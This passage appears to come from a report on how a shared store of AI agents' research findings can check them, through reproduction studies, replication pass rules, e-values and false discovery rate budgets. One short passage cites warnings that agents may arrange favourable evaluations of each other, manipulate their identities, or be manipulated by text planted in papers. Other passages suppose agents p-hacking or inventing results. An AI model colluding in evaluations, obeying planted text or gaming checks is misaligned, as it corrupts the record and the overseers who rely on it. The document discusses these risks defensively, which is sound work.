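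Agents reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper. When SAI left out experiments that had not run, had stopped early or had needed more hardware than it had, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. A large part of the shortfall therefore came from experiments that the agents never completed. In 58 of the 92 papers, agents reproduced 40% of the claims or fewer, and 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, describes these near the start as papers that could not be reproduced. 程 later cautions that failing to reproduce a result is very different from finding fraud.

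Some of the failures point to faults in the papers. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. Another contained a table of scores from a judging model, but the released code included neither that model nor any script that could produce the table. Four other papers used models that are no longer available. Nobody can rerun those experiments exactly, however good the original work was, which is a reason to prefer experiments on models whose weights the store can keep.

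Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a larger effort, in which 1,221 volunteers used coding agents to test 2,226 ICML papers in 19 days. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. At least 26% therefore had neither, so the tests of those papers were inconclusive. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A store that accepted the first team's verdict would sometimes have decided differently if another team had gone first.

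### A failed result or a failed attempt

A checker can fail to reproduce a result because the result is wrong, because the paper leaves out something essential, or because the checker lacks the skill or patience to finish. Only the first reason should count against the claim.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, measured how well agents reproduce recent work. They took 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference and chose one central result from each to reproduce, setting the required accuracy and a computing budget. For one paper, the agent had to train a system that classifies satellite images and reach the reported accuracy of 79.42%, within a set tolerance. The agent received the paper and whatever the authors had released, and had to install the software and run the experiment itself.

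Four agents each attempted every paper once. A separate language model graded their logs and output, giving no credit for a number copied from the paper or written into the code. Human graders, who did not see its scores, mostly agreed with its verdicts.

| What the original authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 33 | 27% |
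| No code, so the agent had to write it | 33 | 15% |

The agents failed on most papers even with everything they needed, often through their own mistakes. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up early. The most common error, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to write the whole method without comparing any intermediate step with the paper's numbers. Some of the original results may also be wrong, but the number is unknown because the benchmark did not have people attempt the same reproductions. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier project that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code, which suggests that a patient checker can do much better than 15%.

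Three of the four agents used open-weight models, and stronger commercial models would probably succeed more often. Agents using such models already score near the maximum on CORE-Bench, an easier test that asks them to rerun code from papers known to be reproducible. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues warn that accuracy on that benchmark hides problems such as shortcuts and unreliable performance. PaperBench is closer to a full replication, because agents must repeat 20 machine-learning papers from scratch without the original code. A store should judge its checkers on the kind of repeat it wants, since success at reruns is weak evidence that an agent can rebuild a method.

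Suppose that checkers in the running example complete only half of their replications, and that whether they finish doesn't depend on whether the finding is true. They test 50 true findings and 102 false ones, and pass 40 of the true ones and about 3 of the false ones. True findings still make up 94% of the results admitted to the store, but there are now only 40 of them. Recording every unfinished attempt as a failed replication would label 50 untested true findings as doubtful, in addition to the 10 that the completed tests missed by chance, and other agents might then abandon 60 ideas that work.

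An ambiguous paper is harder to classify, because the checker can finish the work and still test the wrong thing. The Russian news report *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье* (2026) describes a study in which agents tried to reproduce astronomy results. In one case, the researchers chose 12 reasonable versions of an analysis in advance and ran them all on the same data. The versions differed in which objects they included, which parts of the sky they left out and how they corrected the measured distances.

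The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (one kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Only one version matched the published value of about 2.70. The paper had stated the distance correction that this version required, but the agents did not realise how much it mattered until they saw its effect. A checker that had tried only one version would most likely have reported a failure.

The study found similar ambiguities in 11 of 13 papers from *Nature*. It distinguishes calculation errors, methods that are not fully specified, and failures to connect details that the paper does contain. It also warns against relying too much on a match, because an agent can reach the published number by chance or through one of several acceptable methods. Whether a difference counts as a failure depends on the pass rule, but the store can at least require checkers to report which of these problems they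 found.

Old data can change as well. Pielke, who has studied hurricane damage in the United States, used Claude Code to repeat a paper that he co-wrote in 1999. The original had found much larger losses in La Niña years, when part of the Pacific is unusually cool, than in El Niño years, when it is warm. The repeat used newer temperature records, slightly different thresholds and an updated way of comparing damage over time. A few years changed category, and the number of El Niño years between 1925 and 1997 fell from 22 to 20. A checker that insisted on identical counts would have reported an error, but the original finding held. It also held in the 28 hurricane seasons since the original study, which is stronger evidence because the original study's choices could not have been tuned to those seasons.

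Claims that a result has failed need checking too. Pielke describes an anonymous AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The auditors listed 147 serious problems but said that none overturned a paper's core result. They did not release their code or data, so others could not easily tell real errors from false alarms. A store can avoid this by requiring checkers to submit their code, data and logs, just as the original agent must.

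### What makes a checker independent

A replication is useful only if the checker would probably get a different answer when the original is wrong. One threat is that a checker that knows the published result can keep adjusting its analysis until it gets the same answer, as in p-hacking. In the running example, a checker that tried up to five independent analyses of each finding and stopped at the first success would lower the share of true results from 94% to 80%, the same drop as from five looks at the sealed data. The astronomy researchers avoided this by fixing all 12 versions in advance and comparing them with the published value only after running every one. A store could get much the same protection by freezing the checker's plan and, where possible, hiding the original result.

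The people and agents behind the two studies can also have common interests. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that agents may arrange favourable evaluations of each other or manipulate their identities. A paper might even contain text meant to manipulate the agent evaluating it. A store can reduce the risk of arranged evaluations by assigning checkers at random and excluding those with the same operator as the original agent, if it knows who the operators are.

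Shared flaws are harder to prevent because they can arise without either agent intending them. Suppose both agents misread a benchmark's instructions and count unanswered questions as correct. Even if the second agent writes new code, uses new problems and follows a frozen plan, it will still confirm the first agent's false gain.

If a fifth of the 204 false findings in the running example rest on such a flaw, about 41 pass every replication by a checker with the same flaw. About 4 more pass by chance. The store then has 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 64% are true, no better than if every agent had honestly run one analysis. The table also shows the effect of a second replication by a checker with the same flaws.

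| False findings that rest on a shared flaw | True after one replication | True after a second replication with the same flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 84% | 86% |
| 10% | 76% | 76% |
| 20% | 64% | 61% |
| 50% | 43% | 39% |

If shared flaws account for more than about a tenth of the false findings, repeating the replication with the same kind of checker slightly lowers the share of true results in the store. Each round rejects a fifth of the remaining true findings by chance, while false findings with shared flaws pass every time. A different checker helps even if it is far from fully independent. If shared flaws account for 20% of the false findings, a second checker that repeats only half of those flaws would raise the share of true results to 75%.

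Nobody seems to know which row describes a real store. Maier writes that the alphaXiv agents shared blind spots because many ran on the same model families, but he gives no rate. The closest evidence comes from reviewing, where Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped far more than human reviewers' did. In Waks and Glocker's test, nearly all the models, which came from three companies, missed the same two omissions, so a checker from another company may still miss what the first one missed.

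Replication would be fairly easy to study. Researchers could plant misleading instructions in a set of papers, have agents from several model families repeat the work, and count how often they make the same mistake. If two agents each make an error in 20% of papers, they would both err in only 4% if their errors were independent. If they both err in close to 20%, the second agent adds almost nothing as a check on that kind of error. The public logs from RECLAIM would be a good place to start, because four models attempted the same 100 papers.

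A store may still need people to catch some errors. Most of the alphaXiv agents that wrote up null results drew the same wrong conclusion from them, so another agent might have approved that conclusion. A human expert wouldn't need to repeat the whole experiment to notice that a weak test cannot prove the absence of an effect.

### When the experiment is physical

An agent can rerun a program on another computer, but repeating a physical experiment requires materials and instruments. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* gives the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory whose developers reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny focused on how the laboratory had identified its products. The survey concludes that such a success depends on trustworthy characterisation, or working out what a sample contains.

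New data are sometimes not enough to expose a false claim. If the software that identifies crystals mistakes one compound for another, rerunning it on the same measurements will repeat the mistake. The false claim would also pass if a second robot made and measured a fresh sample but sent the data to the same software. An independent check needs either another method of identification or an expert who interprets the measurements without knowing which compound the robot was trying to make.

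A replicator also needs to know what happened during the experiment, because agents in a laboratory change their methods as they work. Luthra and colleagues had a team of Claude agents run X-ray experiments on films of tiny crystals for more than 50 hours, with one scientist setting the goals. In the first experiment, the team changed the region of the signal it analysed, its model of measurement noise and the rule for choosing where to measure next. A paper that described only the final settings would leave out choices that may have affected the result.

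To preserve those choices, Luthra and colleagues kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents themselves. Another agent, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the work to reconstruct who had proposed, approved or corrected each step. It could have shared blind spots with the agents it examined, so human annotators and two OpenAI models independently labelled some of the same material. In the audit, 59% to 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant.

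Even a complete record cannot show whether the sample was unusual, so a store could check a physical result in stages, starting with a second analysis of the raw measurements. Another laboratory could then measure the same sample, which would reveal a badly calibrated instrument. Finally, that laboratory could make and measure a new sample, which would reveal whether the first was unusual. Until the last stage is complete, other agents should be able to see that the finding rests on a single sample.

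## Deciding whether a result has passed

A replication's estimate almost never equals the original one, so the store needs a rule for deciding whether the new estimate supports the claim. The store has to set this rule before the checker starts work, because a checker that can choose among several reasonable rules afterwards can p-hack the verdict.

### Four rules and three replications

Suppose an agent reports that language models bargain harder under one instruction than under another. It ran 64 negotiations with each instruction and found a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. A store could judge a replication by any of these rules:

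- The new effect is statistically significant and in the same direction.
- The original estimate lies inside the new study's 95% confidence interval.
- The new estimate lies inside a 95% prediction interval, the range where it should fall 95% of the time if both studies measure the same effect. This interval allows for chance error in both studies.
- The new effect is equivalent to zero, meaning that it is reliably smaller than the smallest effect that would matter (here, 0.2 standard deviations). This rule identifies failures.

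The table applies them to three invented replications.

| Rule | 175 per group, effect 0.25 | 20 per group, effect 0.05 | 175 per group, effect 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant in the same direction | Yes | No | No |
| Original estimate inside new interval | No (0.04 to 0.46) | Yes (−0.57 to 0.67) | No (−0.21 to 0.21) |
| New estimate inside prediction interval | Yes (0.10 to 0.90) | Yes (−0.21 to 1.21) | No (0.10 to 0.90) |
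| Equivalent to zero | No | No | Yes |

The replication with 20 negotiations per group is the weakest of the three, yet it satisfies both interval rules because its intervals are wide enough to include almost anything. A checker that wanted to approve a claim under either rule could run a tiny study. The significance rule gives the same verdict on a small, inconclusive study and a large one that found no effect big enough to matter. The equivalence rule separates those two, because only the large study can rule out such an effect.

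### The same studies under different rules

Two large projects show how much the choice of rule matters. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. The more recent SCORE programme covered the social and behavioural sciences and involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's replication results for 274 claims from 164 papers.

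| Rule | 2015 project | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in the same direction | 36% | 49% |
| Original estimate inside new interval | 47% | 29% |
| New estimate inside prediction interval | Not among its five measures | 51% |
| Replicators judge that it replicated | 39% | 51% |
| Original and new data together are significant | 68% | 75% |

SCORE applied 13 rules, and the success rates ranged from 29% to 75%, partly because not every rule could be applied to every paper. Neither project tested for equivalence to zero. The most similar measure in SCORE checks whether the original and new estimates are close to each other, and 45% of the papers with a clear answer passed.

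The interval rule was more lenient than the significance rule in the 2015 project but much stricter in SCORE, probably because SCORE's replications were larger. Their median sample was 545 participants, against roughly 70 in the 2015 project, so their intervals were narrower and excluded more of the original estimates.

Some replications would fail under these rules even if every original result were correct. If all the original effects in the 2015 project had been real and accurately estimated, about 89 of 97 replications should have been significant, but 35 were. For a subset of 73 studies, the Open Science Collaboration calculated that the replication's 95% confidence interval should contain the original estimate 78.5% of the time if both studies measured the same effect; it did so 41% of the time. The expected share is below 95% because the original estimate also contains chance error.

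The most generous rule, which combines the old and new data, is unsuitable for a store. Suppose the replication of the bargaining study also has 64 negotiations per group and finds an effect of zero. The combined estimate is 0.25 with a p-value just under 0.05, so the claim passes because of the original data, which the replication was meant to check.

The best rule for admitting a claim seems to be that a large enough replication finds a significant effect in the same direction. The running example uses this rule to reach its figure of 94% true results after one replication. A store could mark a claim as failed only if the new effect is equivalent to zero, and as undecided if it neither passes nor fails. Tyner and colleagues warn that one failed replication does not show the original claim was wrong. A successful replication does not prove the claim either, because both studies may share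 a faulty measure.

### Why the original effect is usually too large

In SCORE, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The 2015 project found a similar drop, from an average of 0.40 to 0.20. Selection would cause a drop even if all the original effects were real, though some may not be.

Suppose the true difference in the bargaining study is 0.3 standard deviations. With 64 negotiations per group, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, and only estimates above 0.35 are significant. Every significant estimate is therefore larger than the truth, and their average is about 0.47. An agent that tries several analyses and reports the largest estimate also inflates the result. The largest of five independent estimates would average about 0.5 even without a significance filter.

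A checker that assumes the true effect is the reported 0.5 will calculate that 64 per group gives 80% power. If the true effect is 0.3, that sample gives only about 40% power, and the checker needs about 175 per group to reach 80%. The required sample is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so an effect half as large needs four times the data.

The table shows what happens when checkers replicate the running example's pool of 100 true and 204 false findings at each level of power:

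| Power of the replication | True findings admitted | False findings admitted | Share of true results | True findings turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 5 | 89% | 60 |
| 80% | 80 | 5 | 94% | 20 |

Low power barely reduces the quality of the findings the store admits, so its operators might never notice the problem. But it causes the store to reject more true findings. At 40% power, 23% of the findings that miss significance are true, compared with 9% at 80% power. This is a further reason to label findings that miss significance as undecided.

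The checker doesn't know the true effect when it plans the study, so it has to base the sample size on something else. It could reduce the original estimate by the average shrinkage in the store's earlier replications, but this will overstate how much real effects shrink if the average includes false claims. The checker could instead plan for the smallest effect that matters. If that is 0.2 standard deviations, the study needs a sample of about 390 per group.

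SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect, which is the usual measure. But a study with the project's median sample of 545 participants would detect a correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time, so some of the failed replications may have missed effects that are real but small.

Inflation is also a reason not to require the original estimate to lie inside the replication's interval. If the original estimate is 0.5 and the true effect is 0.3, a replication with 175 per group meets that requirement about half the time. One with 1,000 per group meets it less than 1% of the time, even though it would almost always detect the effect. Whatever the verdict, the store should display the new estimate prominently, because other agents would otherwise plan their experiments around the inflated one.

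### Agents that stop when the evidence looks good

A replication's planned sample size protects against false positives only if the checker sticks to it. Suppose a checking agent runs negotiations in up to ten equal batches, calculates a p-value after each, and stops at the first one below 5%. If there is no effect, it will still report one about 19% of the time. An agent with no limit on the number of batches is certain to reach significance eventually.

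Forbidding the agent to check its results partway through would solve this, but it would waste computing time when the answer is obvious early. Statisticians have developed a measure of evidence, the e-value, that allows continuous checking. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) defines it as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no effect. A large e-value is evidence of an effect.

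A checker can build an e-value by placing imaginary bets. Suppose it compares prompts A and B on new mathematics problems and considers only problems that exactly one prompt solves. If the prompts are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being the one that succeeds. The checker starts with $1 and bets 40% of its money on B each time, so its money is multiplied by 1.4 when B succeeds and by 0.6 when A does. The average of 1.4 and 0.6 is 1, so if the prompts are equally good, the checker ends with $1 on average, whenever it decides to stop.

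Suppose the checker stops and declares B better as soon as it has $20. If this happened in more than 5% of studies with equally good prompts, the average final amount would exceed $1 (5% of $20), which is impossible in a fair game. The false positive rate is therefore at most 5%, even if the checker checks the results after every problem.

If B succeeds on 15 of the first 19 such problems, the checker has 1.4¹⁵ × 0.6⁴ = $20.16 and can stop. An ordinary test with a sample of 19 fixed in advance would give a p-value of about 0.01 for the same data. The e-value only just passes at the 5% level, so the freedom to stop early reduces the test's power. The checker must also place each bet before it sees the outcome, since a bet placed afterwards would always win.

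### POPPER's automated tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system in which agents use e-values to test hypotheses stated in ordinary language. One agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis, having seen only descriptions of the available data. A second model checks that the consequence is relevant, and another agent writes the code and calculates a p-value. POPPER converts the p-value from each test into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches a threshold, which is 10 for a false positive rate of 10%.

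In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling protein in the immune system. The reported figures fit a conversion from p-value to e-value of 0.5/√*p*. The first test looked for physical interactions between proteins and gave a p-value of 1, so the e-value was 0.5. The second found that the gene's activity correlated with that of related genes (*p* = 0.0088), which multiplied the total by 5.3, to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth examined rare genetic variants (*p* = 0.00047) and raised the total to 30.78, well over the threshold. That total is consistent with counting the failed third test as another factor of 0.5.

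Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of the data so that no real relationships remained. They used two sets of gene hypotheses and DiscoveryBench, a collection of published hypotheses from six fields. The target was a false positive rate of 10%.

| Version | False positive rate: DiscoveryBench | False positive rate: interleukin-2 | False positive rate: interferon-gamma |
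|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| A standard method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

The full system had between 58% and 64% power. It matched nine human experts on the interleukin-2 task, with no significant difference in this small sample, and worked almost ten times faster.

These error rates depend on the agents producing valid p-values. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, the false positive rate rose to 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 hypotheses. E-values cannot correct a badly designed test or a misread p-value, and misread p-values were the most common cause of failure. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Shuffled data are also an easy test, because they contain none of the misleading correlations that can make a false hypothesis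 look true in real data.

Even if the false positive rate were at the target, a store would still contain many false entries. At POPPER's rates on DiscoveryBench, the running example would produce about 64 true findings and 93 false ones. A store has to control errors across all the hypotheses tested. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) points out that POPPER is designed to control the error in testing a single hypothesis.

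### A budget for false discoveries

The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted findings that are false. If a store keeps it at 5%, about 95% of its findings will be true on average, whatever share of the tested hypotheses was true. Older methods for controlling it need all the p-values at once, but a store receives submissions one at a time and has to decide on each before seeing later ones.

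Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, applies a method called LORD to this problem. LORD treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends some of it, and each accepted finding earns some back, so later thresholds become more generous after a success. If α is the target rate, W₀ the starting budget and γ a fixed series of weights that add up to 1, the threshold for submission *t* is:

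threshold = γ(*t*) × W₀ + (α − W₀) × the sum of γ(*t* − *s*) over every earlier accepted submission *s*

With α = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.005, the first five weights are about 0.0535, 0.0116, 0.0099, 0.0082 and 0.0070. Sargsyan works through an example of five successive attempts to improve a program that classifies wines.

| Submission | Calculation of the threshold | Threshold | p-value | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
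| 1 | 0.0535 × 0.005 | 0.0003 | 0.00009 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.045 × 0.0535 | 0.0025 | 0.048 | No |
| 3 | 0.0099 × 0.005 + 0.045 × 0.0116 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0082 × 0.005 + 0.045 × (0.0099 + 0.0535) | 0.0029 | 0.32 | No |
| 5 | 0.0070 × 0.005 + 0.045 × (0.0082 + 0.0116) | 0.0009 | 0.14 | No |

The second submission would also have passed under a fixed 5% threshold. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, Sargsyan found a false discovery rate of about 1% with the approach above and 41% with the fixed threshold.

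The strict thresholds also reject many true findings. A study designed for 80% power at the 5% threshold has only about 20% power at the first threshold in the table, and would need about 2.6 times as much data to reach 80% power there. Agents therefore have to know their threshold before they choose a sample size.

A long run of failures makes passing even harder. If the first 99 submissions all fail, the hundredth needs a p-value below about 0.000002. An operator who submits many poor ideas could use up the budget for everyone else. Separate budgets for each operator would prevent this, but the guarantee would then apply to each operator's findings and not strictly to the store as a whole. An operator could also open new accounts to get new budgets.

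The choice of method can greatly affect how many real improvements are detected. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) simulated an agent that proposes changes to a model one after another, where 5% of the changes were real improvements. Given the same e-values for 500 changes, four methods detected between 42% and 89% of the real improvements, with false discoveries below 0.1% for all four.

### When submissions depend on each other

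LORD's guarantee assumes that the p-value of a false hypothesis is independent of the other p-values. Submissions to a shared store can easily violate this assumption. If the store tests 20 prompts on the same 800 sealed problems, and those problems happen to suit step-by-step answers, several useless prompts may pass together. An agent that sees which prompts passed can then design its next prompt around the same chance feature of those problems.

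Sargsyan solves this by giving each hypothesis its own part of the sealed data, assigned before any testing. This preserves the guarantee, but with 20 submissions, each would get only 40 problems.

In *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023), Xu and Ramdas prove that a method called e-LOND controls the false discovery rate whatever the dependence between the submissions' e-values. The *t*-th submission passes if its e-value is at least 1 divided by its threshold level, which is α × γ(*t*) × (number of findings accepted so far + 1). The equivalent method for p-values needs the p-values to be independent or to have a form of positive dependence. Otherwise, it has to divide its thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*t*, which is about 5 by the hundredth submission.

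The protection requires much stronger evidence if agents start with p-values. With the weights in the table, the first submission to e-LOND needs an e-value of about 370. Under POPPER's conversion, that takes a p-value of about 0.000002, whereas the equivalent method for p-values requires only 0.0027. Agents would do better to collect their evidence as e-values from the start. If decisions can wait, a store could also make them in batches, using a method by Wang and Ramdas that also works under any dependence.

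Each e-value still has to be valid on its own, and reusing data can prevent that. In another simulation, Guo tested changes that brought no real benefit in one of two required settings. When the agent settled on its change before seeing the test data, 0.05% of these changes passed. When it used the test data to choose the best of 64 versions and tested that version on the same data, 3.8% passed. Testing the chosen version on new data lowered the rate to 0.06%.

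Dependence between observations within a single test can do even more damage. Guo simulated observations that came in clusters of near-duplicates, like benchmark problems made from one template. Treating every observation as independent led to false passes in 73% of cases. Counting each cluster as one observation reduced this to 1.3%.

### How closely a benchmark score has to match

Reruns of benchmark experiments need a different rule because they test whether the same method gives the same score. Scores will differ slightly with new random seeds, so the store has to set a tolerance.

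Suppose a method's accuracy has a standard deviation of one point between seeds. The original agent and the checker each average the same number of runs on the same problems. If the paper is accurate, their averages should differ by less than the following tolerance 95% of the time:

| Seeds on each side | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points |
| 4 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points |
| 25 | 0.6 points |

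If a paper reports 78% from one run, a rerun that scores 76% is unremarkable. If both figures are averages of ten runs, the same gap is a sign that something is wrong. A rerun that scores well above the reported figure is also worth investigating, because the code may not match the paper's description.

The checker first has to know how much results vary between seeds, which is hard to estimate reliably from a few runs. If four runs have a standard deviation of one point, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7 points. A store could get a better estimate by pooling the variation from many similar methods on the same benchmark. This would also stop an agent from gaining a wide tolerance by submitting a few unusually erratic runs.

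These tolerances apply only when the result is checked on the same problems. With 500 new problems, chance differences between the two sets could shift an accuracy of 78% by about 5 points. The checker should therefore run both the new method and the old one on the new problems and test the difference in accuracy.

A gain can match the paper's score and still not be worth recording, since even a reproducible gain of 0.2 points may be too small to matter. Guo's gate deals with this by requiring each improvement to exceed a margin set in advance. In the prompt experiment, a margin of one point would require the whole confidence interval for B's gain to lie above one point instead of above zero.

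## Choosing which results to check and what it costs

A busy store cannot run every check on every result. The table below uses the running example to compare what each gate achieves and how much work it takes. In every row, agents test the same 1,000 hypotheses and report the best of five analyses unless a frozen plan prevents it.

| Gate | True findings admitted | False findings admitted | Share true | True findings lost | Checks needed |
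|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 204 | 33% | 0 | None |
| Rerun of the same code | 100 | 204 | 33% | 0 | 304 reruns |
| Frozen plan, always followed | 80 | 45 | 64% | 20 | 1,000 automatic comparisons of plan and run |
| Frozen plan, with secret pilots for 30% of hypotheses | 86 | 93 | 48% | 14 | 1,000 automatic comparisons |
| Reviewed plan | 80 | 45 | 64% | 20 | 1,000 plan reviews |
| One sealed test | 80 | 5 | 94% | 20 | 304 tests |
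| Replication | 80 | 5 | 94% | 20 | 304 replications |
| Replication, with a shared flaw behind a fifth of the false findings | 80 | 45 | 64% | 20 | 304 replications |
| Frozen plan, then replication | 64 | 1 | 98% | 36 | 125 replications |

The rerun does badly only because nobody in this example invents numbers. Plan review does no better than a frozen plan here, but it could if reviewers could pick out true hypotheses. The sealed test does as well as replication and usually takes fewer resources, because the store only has to run the agent's finished code. However, it does not detect code that does not match the paper.

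### Combining gates

With frozen plans, the store has to replicate only 125 findings instead of 304. But it loses 16 more true findings than with replication alone, because each true effect has to reach significance in a single planned analysis and again in the replication.

The store could recover most of these by making the replications larger. The data needed for 304 replications would be enough for 125 replications each 2.4 times as large, which would raise their power from 80% to about 99%. The store would then admit 79 true findings and 1 false one.

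If two checks catch errors independently, their order affects the cost but not the final share of true results. The cheaper check should usually go first, so that fewer results need the expensive one. Suppose agents run one analysis per hypothesis and replace one in ten negative results with an invented positive one. They submit about 213 findings, and reruns remove the 88 invented ones before replication. The reruns save money if each costs less than about 41% of a replication (88/213). A frozen plan has to come first regardless of cost, because the agent must commit to an analysis before it sees the results.

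Combining two entry checks helps less when both miss the same error. If 41 false findings come from a scoring rule that the checker also misreads, they will probably pass both a frozen plan and a replication. The store would then hold 64 true findings and about 42 false ones, so only 60% would be true.

### Before entry or after use

Replicating every result before entry puts much of the effort into results that nobody will use. Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, estimated this waste by simulating a research community that runs 100 experiments per round. About nine of the 100 examine a real effect, and the tests have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. Under one policy, scientists try to replicate every significant result and publish only those that replicate successfully. Under the other, they publish every significant result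 and try to replicate only those that attract interest, roughly the top tenth by citations.

Both policies confirmed about the same number of true and interesting effects, but replicating first took around ten more experiments per round, about 10% of the total effort. The extra effort rose to nearly 40% when a good theory guided the choice of experiments, because more results were significant and needed replication. It reached 50% or more when well-supported null results also counted as findings. Waiting still took fewer experiments under simulated p-hacking, and would lose this advantage only if all results were equally interesting.

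Publishing before replicating also means more papers to review. Lewandowsky and Oberauer put the extra reviewing and editing at 188 hours per round. Waiting to replicate means ten fewer replications, so it saves time overall if each takes more than about 19 hours of work, as most psychology experiments do. If agents do all the work, reviewing is cheap too, and waiting still saves money, but perhaps not much. Ten replications at $3.11 each, the average cost of an AgentRxiv paper, would come to about $31, which could easily be less than the damage from one popular false entry.

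*Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) models how far readers should trust a claim given its published record. Researchers in the model either test a new hypothesis or repeat a published one, and each claim's tally is its number of published positive results minus its number of published negative ones. In the optimistic scenario, which uses the same numbers as the running example, most claims with one successful replication are true. In the pessimistic scenario, only one hypothesis in 1,000 is true, power is 60%, the false positive rate is 10%, and many negative results and replications go unpublished. A claim in that scenario needs a tally of at least five to be probably true.

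When researchers in the model aimed their replications at claims with low positive tallies, more true claims reached high tallies, but the share of true claims at any given tally hardly changed. Choosing replication targets well therefore lets a store confirm more true findings for the same effort, but it does not make each confirmed finding more reliable.

In the model, hiding failed replications made the record less reliable. Hiding negative results on new hypotheses did little harm and sometimes helped, because when these were published, researchers who chose claims at random spent much of their effort repeating null results. In a store with 875 null results and 125 positive findings, seven out of eight random replications would go to null results. The model does not count the effort wasted on repeating unreported failures, so a store should still keep its null results but direct most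 replications to positive findings.

Both models leave out what happens before a finding is checked, which is an important gap for a store of agents' results. Lewandowsky and Oberauer count experiments, but not the work that others build on a false finding before anyone checks it. McElreath and Smaldino describe the long run, after replications have had time to separate true claims from false ones, but an agent that finds an entry within minutes of its submission sees only the first positive result.

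Two other assumptions may fail. Both models treat the errors of successive studies as independent, which is doubtful when the same language model runs them. Lewandowsky and Oberauer also assume that interest in a finding is unrelated to whether it is true, but in a store where agents search for the highest accuracy, the most popular entries may be the most exaggerated.

### When a provisional label is enough

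A store can admit a result immediately and mark it as provisional until somebody checks it. This is better than keeping it out if the expected gain from early use exceeds the expected damage. If *s* is the share of candidate findings that are true, *g* the gain from using a true one early and *c* the cost of using a false one, the condition is:

*s* × *g* > (1 − *s*) × *c*

Without frozen plans, *s* is 33%, so the benefit of using a true finding early has to be about twice the harm of using a false one. With frozen plans, *s* is 64%, and the benefit only has to be a little over half the harm. A store that requires frozen plans can therefore use provisional labels much more freely.

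How long a check takes also matters. If a rerun takes ten minutes, agents gain little from seeing the result sooner, so the store may as well keep it out until the rerun finishes. If a check requires a new language model or a second laboratory, keeping the result out could delay useful work for weeks.

But a long wait also gives errors time to spread. If every paper, including each follow-up, prompts one new paper per hour, a false entry leads to seven later papers after three hours and more than a thousand after ten. The alphaXiv agents built on each other's work far less than this, so the example is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

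Lewandowsky and Oberauer worry that readers will trust unreplicated results too much, because papers often keep their credibility after a retraction or a failed replication. They propose publishing new findings provisionally, with an invitation to replicate them and an embargo of perhaps a year on citations and media coverage. Researchers who replicated a finding would become co-authors. If the replication failed, the original authors would publicly withdraw the paper and credit the replicators.

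A year is far too long for agents, but a store can enforce an embargo more strictly than a journal can. A warning in the text may not be enough, because agents readily adopted false documents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The search function could instead return provisional entries only to agents that plan to test them or that accept a provisional label on their own results. When a finding fails, the store could then suspend every entry that depends on it.

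This requires a record of which results depend on which others. *Traxia* (2026) proposes replacing the static paper with a machine-readable object that contains its reasoning, sources and replication record. An agent could then check whether anyone had confirmed a claim before relying on it.

### Money, hours and delay

For small computational studies, the part of the checking that machines do is cheap. Reviews in the alphaXiv agents' journal cost less than four cents each. If a replication costs as much as an AgentRxiv paper, replicating all 304 findings in the running example would cost about $950, and replicating the 125 findings from frozen plans would cost about $390. The real cost would probably be higher, because many attempts fail. At the success rates of the best agent in RECLAIM, a store would need two to seven attempts for each completed reproduction.

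Experiments that train language models cost far more than this. In Research City, Asaria and colleagues ration computing time and leave proposals and reviews almost free.

Human time is harder to find. Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed that reviewing a paper takes three days. At that rate, one person would need about four working years to review 304 findings, or about 195 days to review only the 65 that pass both a frozen-plan check and a replication. People should therefore review findings late in the process, or review only a sample.

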